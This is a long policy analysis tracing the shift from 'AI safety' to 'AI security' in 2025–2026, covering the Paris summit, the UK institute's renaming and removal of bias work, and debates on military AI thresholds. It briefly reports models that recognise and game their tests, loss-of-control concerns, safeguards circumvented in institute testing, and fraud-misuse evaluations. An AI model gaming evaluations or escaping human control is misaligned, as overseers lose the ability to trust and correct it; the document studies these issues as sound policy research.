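In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) object that military classification adds to the existing secrecy of AI companies and prevents outsiders from checking how well a system works. The usual defence is that some information is too dangerous to publish. Hendrycks and colleagues observe, for example, that nobody can take back a bioweapon recipe once it is public. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the pass mark or exclude independent testers who could obtain clearances.

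Events have supported the critics on secrecy. The June 2026 order relies on a classified benchmark. IAPS and Rosen both support the order, but IAPS complains in its response that nobody outside government appears to have a role in the process. Rosen adds that the order leaves open which factors decide whether a model is covered and how much of this the public will learn.

A related objection is that security agencies look for adversaries and may neglect harm that no adversary causes. This applies weakly to the three advocacy texts, which all include loss of control. But the examples of "demonstrable risks" in the US centre's 2025 remit do not include it, and the 2026 order sets its threshold by cyber capabilities alone. American officials narrowed the advocates' broad idea of security when they adopted it, while Kyle's statement to Parliament in Britain kept the broader idea. Social harms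 fared worse. The Gladstone report dealt only with catastrophic risks, so its argument never covered harms such as biased hiring tools.

### Weaker safety thresholds for military AI

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, base their main objection on safety engineering. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods for deciding how much risk a society should accept. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in daily life. In his view, engineers in a democracy measure the risk, and the public and its representatives decide whether it is acceptable.

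Engineers can then test a particular system against a numerical target. Many industries use safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. The lowest level allows failure in up to 10% of cases, and the highest in no more than 0.01%. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets its target in a specific setting.

Frontier AI has no agreed numbers of this kind. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have instead used tests of general capabilities and "safety cases" that lack a proper threshold, a practice they call "safety revisionism". If officials also believe that falling behind China is the greatest danger, armed forces have an excuse to accept systems that would fail ordinary military standards. Khlaaf and West accuse the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which assessed generative AI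 for defence, of testing capabilities in this way, and they see a similar approach at the UK institute. Their criticism therefore applies to much of the AI safety field as well as to its security rhetoric.

Their most serious example is Israel's use of general-purpose models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted communications for targeting, despite the models' known weakness in Arabic. The example shows that an army at war will use poorly tested AI, but not that arguments about superintelligence influenced that decision.

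Capabilities and alignment are also worth testing, because failure rates mislead when models can recognise tests, and a model with many possible uses can be dangerous in settings that no safety case describes. Khlaaf and West dismiss such concerns as speculation about autonomy and intent, a position that is harder to defend now that evaluators have to deal with models that game their tests. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that controlling fast-changing AI requires continual adjustment and several layers of defence, because no fixed solution will last.

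But this doesn't settle who decides how many deaths are acceptable. The June 2026 presidential memorandum requires reliable and controllable systems rather than openly inviting lower standards, but it specifies no failure rate. Khlaaf and West's prediction that the arms-race argument would lower military thresholds remains unproven, but they are still right that nobody has set such thresholds publicly.

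### Those who want to halt development

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually to use it. They compare four possible futures by how much of each risk they involve:

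| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private labs | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. On loss of control, they rate a national project no better than light regulation, because they think a government would be no more able than a company to align a superintelligence. Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the proposed Manhattan Project a "suicide race" for similar reasons.

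Supporters of a halt still use security arguments. Barnett and Scher address their research agenda to the "US National Security community" and argue that an Off Switch would help against terrorism and international instability even if fears about alignment proved wrong. The Future of Life Institute (2025) told the Trump administration that mandatory off-switches would protect the presidency from loss of control.

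Hendrycks and colleagues reply that armed forces want the capabilities a halt would forbid, and that no state would trust a treaty it couldn't verify. Barnett and Scher partly concede the point, since many of their roughly 400 research questions concern how to monitor chips and enforce an agreement. The two positions are closer than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections and even mention joint off-switches, and Barnett and Scher ask how a standoff based on sabotage might turn into an agreement.

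### Predictions and events by December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to start taking AI seriously around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after AI hacked critical systems on its own. The June 2026 order fits this forecast fairly well, since it concerns cyber capabilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. But the leading American labs are still rival private companies, and there is nothing like the merged government project he predicted, though his deadline of 2027 or 2028 has not yet passed.

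The prediction that security arguments would reach conservatives has proved more accurate. In 2026 a coalition of groups on the American right asked Trump to require safety tests for the most capable models before release, with government audits like those in aviation and nuclear power, according to Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight*. But the order created only a voluntary arrangement, and Congress has not set up the licensing agency that Gladstone proposed in 2024.

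MAIM is harder to judge, because if states do not openly attack each other's data centres, it could mean that deterrence is working or that they do not yet believe any project is close enough to superintelligence to be worth attacking.

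## February 2025: the Paris AI Action Summit

France and India co-chaired the third global AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the first since Donald Trump's return to the presidency, and it ended three days before Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute. In his speech, US Vice President JD Vance shifted the focus away from AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the joint statement.

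### From "safety" to "action"

The summits had begun to change before Paris. When South Korea hosted the second one in May 2024, it dropped "safety" from the name and made innovation and inclusion core themes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank. Delegates in Seoul still worked on frontier risks. Companies promised to write safety frameworks, and governments agreed to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. The governments hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, according to *Leaked*, an article published shortly before that summit in the newsletter Transformer.

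The French organisers widened the agenda to five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance (Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Anne Bouverot, the French envoy in charge, said in an interview quoted by Tech Policy Press that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks". Transformer reported that she had also dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

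| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themes | Frontier AI risks | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance |
| Countries signing the main declaration | 28, and the EU | 10, and the EU | 57, and the EU |
| Commitments on frontier risks | Shared understanding of risks; risk-based national policies | Thresholds for severe risk; company safety frameworks | No new ones |

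The Paris summit was also much larger. Britain had limited its summit to 100 people from about 30 countries, while France received more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The size made agreement harder but suited France, which wanted investors and announced €109 billion in investment commitments.

The first International AI Safety Report could have connected Paris to the earlier summits. At Bletchley, governments set up the panel behind the report, and the UK government said in May 2024 that it would be ready for Paris. The report, written by about 100 independent experts under Yoshua Bengio, came out at the end of January 2025. Bello (2025), of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD backed it and that the experts would probably present it at the summit.

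Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who was in Paris, recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussions of the report were held in "a back room". Participants who wanted to present company safety frameworks or research on new security threats hastily booked hotels around the city. CSIS found that many companies had kept their Seoul promise to write a framework, but none presented theirs on the main stage, where they preferred to show new products. Bengio spoke at many of the roughly 100 side events, some of which dealt with loss of control. The leaders' final statement doesn't mention the report.

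### Vance's speech

Vance spoke on the second day, during his first foreign trip as vice president. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety". He said safety had been the title of the conference a couple of years before, and that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". He promised that American AI would remain the world's standard, the administration would avoid excessive regulation, AI would be free of "ideological bias", and American workers would benefit.

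In the best-known line of his speech, from a passage about energy, Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about ..." but by building power plants and chip factories. He complained that some of America's friends were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids.

Vance spent much of the speech attacking European regulation. He said that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that its data protection law, the GDPR, left small firms with endless legal costs or the risk of huge fines. He also suspected that safety rules protected large companies from competition. He argued that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. His argument is a reason to be wary of companies that lobby for rules, but it doesn't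 answer the independent experts who had just published a report on the risks.

Vance did acknowledge some security risks. He said that foreign adversaries had "weaponized AI software to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence. He promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that "threaten all of our people". He also warned other countries against buying cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes, while China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat a few yards away.

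In these passages, Vance discussed national security and the protection of models, but he presented misuse almost entirely as something foreign governments do. He didn't mention terrorists, biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. He never used the phrase "AI security", and contrasted "safety" with "opportunity" instead.

Near the end of his speech, Vance described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones, and that holding back on AI would put at risk what Lafayette and the American founders had started. He added that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but said that "focus matters" and didn't specify which concerns he would keep.

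European leaders defended regulation but also talked about growth. President Macron said that AI needed rules to move forward, and promoted France's nuclear power as an advantage in attracting data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke straight after Vance, who had left the room. She said that AI "has to be safe" but also promised to cut red tape (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, Associated Press).

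### The statement and the two refusals

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is about three pages long and sets six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without excessive market concentration
- good effects on jobs
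- environmental sustainability
- international cooperation on governance

The Paris statement contains few concrete measures. Nine countries launched a platform to support public-interest AI, and the signatories backed an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on its effects on jobs. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. But the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". The statement omits the Seoul thresholds, as well as misuse and problems of control, which were both prominent in the Bletchley Declaration.

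The list of signatories that the French presidency published on 11 February includes 57 countries, among them China, India, Japan, Canada and Australia. It has 58 country entries because Estonia appears twice. The European Commission, the UN and the OECD also signed, as did several private organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

The US government gave no reasons for refusing to sign, according to the *Law Gazette*. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. During the summit, *The Times* reported that the United States had insisted on a text with no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, the organisers didn't meet two of these demands, because the final text covers the environment and the UN. It doesn't mention existential risk,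 but given Bouverot's views, the French may have left that out without American pressure.

The United States was already thought unlikely to sign before Vance spoke, so his speech doesn't explain the refusal either. Transformer published a draft dated 30 January that is almost identical to the final text, and the publication already doubted that the new administration would sign. The Biden administration had contributed to the drafting. On 10 February, the day before the speech, sources told reporters that the United States was unlikely to sign the current draft, according to Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025).

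The British government said it agreed with much of the statement. It objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A Downing Street spokesman said the statement didn't reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", and insisted, "This isn't about the US." Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

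Ministers never publicly identified the words they objected to. A British government source said the UK had been unable to amend specific language, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. In April, Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted removed, and the minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *AI: Cross-sector Legislation*, 2025). In July, Baroness Twycross answered another peer's question about the refusal by repeating the February explanation almost word for word (*Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham*, 2025).

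The complaint about national security is accurate, since the statement doesn't mention cyberattacks or weapons. It is a less convincing reason not to sign, because a footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and Britain hosted the first of those. Relations with Washington probably mattered too, despite the denials. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK institute, told Transformer before the summit that the draft contained only platitudes and nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. He also thought that if the United States declined to sign, Britain should strongly consider doing the same. The two motives are compatible, and nothing published so far shows how much each one mattered.

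### Reactions

Both Vance and the summit itself dismayed safety researchers. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, blamed "France's ill-advised Summit statement" for derailing the progress made at Bletchley and Seoul. Stephen Casper compared the event to a climate summit that was renamed the "Energy Action Summit", hosted fossil fuel companies as guests and ignored the scientific reports. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign the statement. Its president, Max Tegmark, told the Deccan Herald that the summit should at least have addressed the concerns in the Safety Report and turned the companies' voluntary commitments into requirements.

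AI companies disagreed with each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned that countries competing for a technological edge could make choices that harm humanity. When asked about regulation in Europe, Sam Altman of OpenAI said Europeans could decide for themselves but "don't have to regulate more".

In Britain, the fact-checking charity Full Fact said that the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on trustworthy AI. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution. Some who welcomed the move away from "AI safety" did not support deregulation. In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone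 and Green, scholars at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, approved of the statement's change of emphasis but regretted that the summit had missed a chance for global governance.

In the RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to restore Bletchley's goals at the next summit, because mixing extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would produce weak agreements on all of them. He argued that governments should instead handle safety and security risks through separate channels, with technical and security experts, and concentrate on the most advanced models. He thought this approach would be less threatening to Vance's vision and more likely to win American support. Like the advocates who had prepared for a Republican government, he saw security as the part of the safety agenda most likely to survive.

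### How far Paris was a turning point

The best evidence that Paris changed policy is what followed the summit. Peter Kyle announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, and CSIS reports widespread rumours in Paris that the US centre would soon drop "safety" too. British official language also changed. In the UK government's *FST letter on AI governance*, apparently written in the weeks before the summit, a minister described Britain as a global leader "in AI governance and safety". By July, Twycross was writing of "a global approach to AI security" and of Britain as a leader in that field. But a civil servant drafting a letter in July would naturally have used the institute's new name, whatever the reason for the renaming.

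Most of the decisions that people associate with the Paris summit were made before it. Leaders meeting in Seoul in May 2024 were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", according to the declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That July, the Carnegie Endowment advised France to resist "U.S.- and UK-led securitization", so at least one observer thought Britain and the United States were already treating AI as a security matter under Sunak and Biden. Keir Starmer's government published its plan for AI-driven growth on 13 January 2025, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI a week later.

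Paris therefore looks more like the moment when these changes became public than their cause. The summit did, however, end the negotiations over frontier risks that governments had held in the series since Bletchley, at least for the time being. Opinions differ on what the British refusal meant for that work. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that it could show a willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy, since Britain continued to fund its institute. The law firm Pinsent Masons thought it was perhaps more a signal to markets and trading partners than a major change of policy.

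The evidence on when Britain decided to rename the institute is circumstantial. On 11 February, a Downing Street spokesman still spoke of ensuring that "safety is baked into AI from the outset", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The decision may already have been made by then, because governments rarely reveal a new name before announcing it. The same spokesman also gave "opportunity and security" as the British position, which suggests that the new vocabulary was already in use. The announcement came three days later, which is very little time to rename a public body and agree a new description of its work, so officials had probably started before Vance spoke. The Munich conference, which was scheduled for that week regardless of his speech, was an obvious occasion for a security announcement.

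## February 2025: the UK institute is renamed and bias leaves its remit

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, and his department explained the change of name four times in ten days. On 14 February 2025 his department issued a press release, and he announced the decision in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. On 24 February he wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, and made a written statement to Parliament. Many sentences recur across the four, but the press release and the speech gave different impressions of the institute's work.

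### How the accounts differ

In the press release, the UK government announced that national security and protection from crime would become "founding principles" of its approach to AI. Every risk it gave as an example, from chemical weapons to fraud, involves people misusing AI. The press release doesn't mention loss of control, which had been one of the institute's four evaluation priorities in 2023.

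In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, delivered that day, Kyle said the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He called the loss of oversight and control of advanced AI "catastrophic" and said it "must be avoided at all costs". In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) left out that passage but kept a warning from the first International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves".

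| | Press release, 14 February | Munich speech, 14 February | Letter to the committee, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No mention | "would be catastrophic" | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |
| Bias and free speech | The institute "will not focus on" them | Its scientists "are not deciding what counts as bias" | It "will not focus on" them; other programmes cover them |
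| Models from any country | No mention | The institute will test them and share results with allies | The institute will test them |
| Continuity | The institute's work "won't change" | No such claim | No such claim |
| Agreement with Anthropic | Announced | No mention | No mention |

The omission from the press release misled people. Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025), published in *Fortune* on 14 February, said that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on "AI running amok". The same day, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) told American readers that the institute would deal only with harms that have "a clear perpetrator". Both were reasonable readings of the press release, but the speech was more accurate. The institute's research agenda, published in May, still included a team working on AI systems that might escape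 human control.

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", but in the same sentence he promised a "renewed focus", and further down the government called the announcement a "reset". In his written statement of 24 February, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) put more weight on continuity. He said that national security would "continue to be" a driving principle, whereas in the press release it was to "become" a founding one. He also said that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This fairly describes most of the institute's research programme, in which misuse had always been the largest part. But bias had been in the institute's published remit since 2023, and ministers had now removed it.

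### The reasons Kyle gave

The first reason Kyle gave the conference was that the change matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, disagreed. In a statement quoted by Say in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he called the narrower focus "out of step with what the public wants and expects". Neither man gave polling figures.

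Kyle offered more evidence on national security and crime. He said that in 2024 AI models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of every model it tested. He also said that thieves had used live deepfakes in a video call to steal $25 million, and that reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year. These are good reasons to study misuse, but they don't explain why the institute needed a new name, since it had produced its findings on weapons and safeguards under the old one.

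Kyle's third reason was economic. "Security and innovation go hand in hand," he said, because businesses will only use AI if they trust it. This fits the government's January plan for AI-driven growth. But the need for trust is also a reason to study bias. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that public opinion could turn against the technology if the government ignored such risks.

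### Washington and the AI companies

Meyer suggested another motive, that Britain was "falling into lockstep" with President Trump. His evidence was mostly that Britain had joined the United States that week in refusing to sign the Paris statement, and that Kyle's talk of unleashing AI resembled Vance's speech.

The promise to keep out of free speech also seems meant to reassure people who suspected that safety bodies wanted to police opinions, the most powerful of whom were in Washington. The institute's founding document doesn't list freedom of speech among the subjects of its evaluations. The nearest subject is disinformation, and Vance had just attacked European rules against "so-called misinformation" as censorship. The institute also had a practical reason to want American goodwill, because it could not force companies to hand over their models and most of the leading developers were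 American. Kyle told the conference that US companies had "shown the lead in taking security risks seriously", and that testing was not "a barrier to market access".

However, no published document shows that American officials asked for the change, and British officials had probably begun preparing it before Vance spoke. Kyle also differed from Vance on the most important point, loss of control. Vance never mentioned it in Paris, but three days later Kyle told allied officials at a conference that it would be a catastrophe.

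Some observers also connected the change with the government's efforts to win over AI companies. In the press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research, and said it hoped to sign more like it. Meyer reported that the deal was not exclusive and that nobody had mentioned financial terms. The Sovereign AI unit, a different part of Kyle's department, was responsible for the deal.

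Doing less about AI risk was unlikely to win over Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". The conflict of interest is a more serious concern, because the same department was now seeking Anthropic's help with growth while its institute tested Anthropic's models for dangers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute responded to the announcement by arguing that such evaluations must be "insulated from industry partnerships" (Khlaaf, 2025).

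### The criminal misuse team

The clearest addition was a team working with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to study how criminals might use AI. According to the AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the institute was advertising in July 2025 for someone to lead this work. It was also recruiting a scientist and an engineer to build tests of AI agents and of models that produce images, sound and video.

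For its early tests, the team worked with other parts of government to write questions such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing, then reworded them to make a large set. It put the questions to various models and used another language model to sort the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, acknowledges the main weaknesses of this method. Each test consisted of a single text question and measured whether the model complied, rather than whether the answer would have helped a criminal.

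Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tried to fix both problems in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They simulated longer conversations about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive. For each crime, they imagined three kinds of offender: a person without technical skills, a person with them and an organised group. They then scored the answers with criteria developed with law enforcement experts. One score measured whether a criminal could use the answer directly, and the other whether the model had found or combined information better than a basic web search.

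The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports the results of more than 20,000 tests on 14 models. In these tests, 88.5% of answers scored low on direct usefulness and 67.5% scored low on information. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, and almost all of these came from open-weight models (which anyone can download) whose safeguards had been weakened or removed. How much a model helped fraudsters depended on whether it still had its training to refuse. Larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful.

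These results are reassuring about text, but they are little guide to the theft Kyle described in Munich, because the tests didn't include fake video or audio. The best protection against fraud in these tests was a model that reliably behaved as its developer intended, so the institute's work on crime depends heavily on ordinary safety engineering.

The work on child sexual abuse material faced a legal obstacle. Creating such images is a crime in all circumstances, so developers couldn't check directly whether their models would produce them. In November 2025 the government introduced measures that would let it authorise a small number of organisations to run these checks under strict conditions. The AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes how the institute helped to shape the legislation and agreed to work with the Home Office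 to design the testing safeguards. In December the institute and Thorn, a child safety organisation, published a protocol that gives developers and model-hosting platforms advice on preventing abuse. This was new work with a practical result, and the phrase "won't change" doesn't seem to cover it.

### Defence, cyber security and foreign models

In the press release, the government also promised closer work with the defence ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. In his letter ten days later, Kyle described these as existing partnerships that would "continue". The government had not said how much of the cooperation was new. Intelligence and security officials had advised the institute's predecessor since 2023, and a later director of the institute, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer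 of the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page.

By May 2025, researchers at the institute were working with the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research to identify the cyberattacks that AI could make most damaging. They worked out which skills a model would need for each attack and built tests of those skills. By then they had more than 80 automated tests. They also asked cyber experts to question models by hand, because automated tests often underestimate what a skilled attacker could get from a model.

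Khlaaf took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate the risks, including cyber vulnerabilities and the leaking of sensitive training data, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would approve these systems before they were ready. Kyle, however, had described a different task for Dstl. It would help assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of frontier models, which mainly means whether a model could help someone make a weapon. That doesn't require the institute to approve models for military use, though Khlaaf is right that a government keen to adopt AI might treat a good result as approval.

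Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The UK government had already put open-source systems within the institute's scope in 2023, but the emphasis on models' country of origin was new. Kyle didn't name China, but early in his speech he mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had surprised the industry a few weeks earlier.

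He said the government could not discuss the results in public but would share them with allies. The institute was later more open about its findings. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* lists a 2026 comparison in which the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In July 2026 the institute also published a joint assessment with the US centre of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

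### What the institute had done on bias

Before 2025 the institute had published two studies on bias, both of which began as demonstrations for the Bletchley Park summit. One, on careers advice for teenagers, tested for "allocative" bias, which affects who gets money or opportunities. The other dealt with "representative" bias, which affects how AI portrays groups of people.

For the second study, researchers repeated a 2023 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, which had shown that image generators produce stereotypes and exaggerate real differences between groups. They gave the same prompts to a newer and wider range of models and took the first 12 pictures from each. The pictures were better, but the stereotypes remained. When they asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly non-white faces. AISI warned that the demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the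 state of the field and were not "robust evaluations research".

The institute's plans for work on bias were more ambitious than the results. Its founding document proposed developing ways to search training data for bias. In October 2024 it offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on the wider effects of AI, and Meyer notes that the subjects it invited included bias in systems used for transport and emergency services. But by then the institute had lost one of its strongest advocates for such work, Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist known for research on algorithmic bias. She became a research director in October 2023, and four months later Hogarth announced that Chowdhury would not continue in the role, partly to concentrate on other projects.

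The institute had published little on bias in the year before Kyle removed it from the remit in February 2025, so the larger loss was of future work. The institute was one of the few outsiders able to examine unreleased models. If its researchers don't check such a model for discrimination, any problem is more likely to be found after the public has started using it.

### From "societal impacts" to "societal resilience"

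The institute also changed how it described its work. In February 2024 it listed "societal impacts" as one of its four subjects for testing, with the career advice study as the main example. Its May 2025 research agenda replaced this heading with "human influence", which covers manipulation, persuasion and deception by AI, and "societal resilience", which covers the disruption that might follow when many people and organisations depend on AI. The institute called societal resilience a new activity for 2025. None of the agenda's six risk areas is about bias or discrimination.

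In July 2025 the resilience team chose four priorities, which the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* sets out:

- reliance on AI for critical decisions, for example in running energy grids
- emotional dependence on AI companions, especially among young people
- fraud and other crime
- instability in financial markets as AI agents react to each other

The team planned to study which groups were most vulnerable to these risks and was also interested in AI in education, healthcare and the justice system. Researchers could find discrimination in any of those areas, but the team didn't set out to look for it.

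The 2025 agenda still includes a plan to study people who ask AI for career advice, but the plan no longer compares groups of users. In 2023 the researchers wanted to know whether a model gave worse advice to girls or to teenagers from poorer families. In 2025 they wanted to know whether advice on careers, health and relationships improved or harmed users' wellbeing.

The institute still did social research, contrary to Meyer's report that it was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks". Its best-known result, published in *Science* in December 2025, was that training a chatbot to argue persuasively about politics could make it up to 51% more persuasive but also made it less accurate. Another large study examined whether chatbots informed or misinformed voters. In 2026 the institute published work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, and on whether AI systems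 admit to being AI when people ask. It also ran a pilot study of AI and workers' productivity with the government's Future of Work Unit.

Some of these studies touch on free speech, since they deal with political argument and the accuracy of what voters read. The institute evidently did not take Kyle's words as a ban on studying political speech. It applied the exclusion of bias more strictly, at least in the subjects it announced.

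The crime work also grew out of the social research. The institute filed its July 2025 post on criminal misuse under "Societal Resilience", and Chris Summerfield, the head of the original work on societal impacts, co-wrote the fraud paper.

### What became of the bias programmes

When the change was announced, Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with bias if the institute would not. In his letter, Kyle wrote that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on "AI assurance", the checks that help organisations establish whether an AI system is trustworthy.

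The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a competition for grants to develop ways of reducing discrimination by AI. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched it in October 2023, and applications closed that December, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). Innovate UK's *Applicant Briefing Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023) required the winners to finish their projects by 31 March 2025. When Kyle cited the scheme as a place where his department was dealing with bias, applications had been closed for over a year and the projects had five weeks left.

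The scheme was also small. Its grants came to just over £465,000, according to *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (December 2025), the final report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That is less than 1% of what the institute receives in a year. The report describes how organisations need demographic data to detect bias but face practical problems with it. This is useful for an employer or a hospital to know, but the challenge paid outside teams to work on solutions and gave nobody the job of testing frontier models for the government.

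AI assurance has had a more complicated history. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which had about 33 staff in spring 2024. On 22 January 2025, a month before Kyle's letter, the unit announced that it was being split up. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) explains where its work went:

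- Assurance moved to the new AI Opportunities Unit.
- Work on responsible AI in the public sector moved to the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services.
- Research on public attitudes moved to a team that helps people get online.

According to the announcement, this would put specialists closer to the people introducing AI, which may be true. Work on assurance continued, but in a unit whose name and purpose were about using AI, and no single team had fairness as its main responsibility.

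Ministers' later answers to Parliament make it hard to tell who is now responsible for bias. In October 2025, Murray (2025), then a minister in the department, repeated that the public-sector work had joined the Government Digital Service. Another answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, describes the unit as "disbanded as a distinct directorate" and says there was "no direct equivalence" between its functions and those of the Government Digital Service. Both answers can be true if the work changed after it moved.

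Part of the work continues through a pilot panel of outside experts, which the Government Digital Service describes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026). The panel advises on government AI projects, transparency and buying AI systems that the public can trust. It covers the government's own use of AI rather than the models themselves.

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that Kyle had made responsible for the whole problem. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, and the Government Digital Service moved to the culture department. The fact sheet on the changes doesn't mention AI assurance or bias in AI.

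### Critics and defenders of the change

Birtwistle accepted that national security was an essential duty of government and praised quick action on crime. He objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias when it could have added security work and kept the rest. He cited the same International AI Safety Report that Kyle had used to warn about the models, because it also describes well-established harms from bias, discrimination and privacy violations. Kyle had acted on the report's warnings about the models and left these other harms to his department's smaller programmes.

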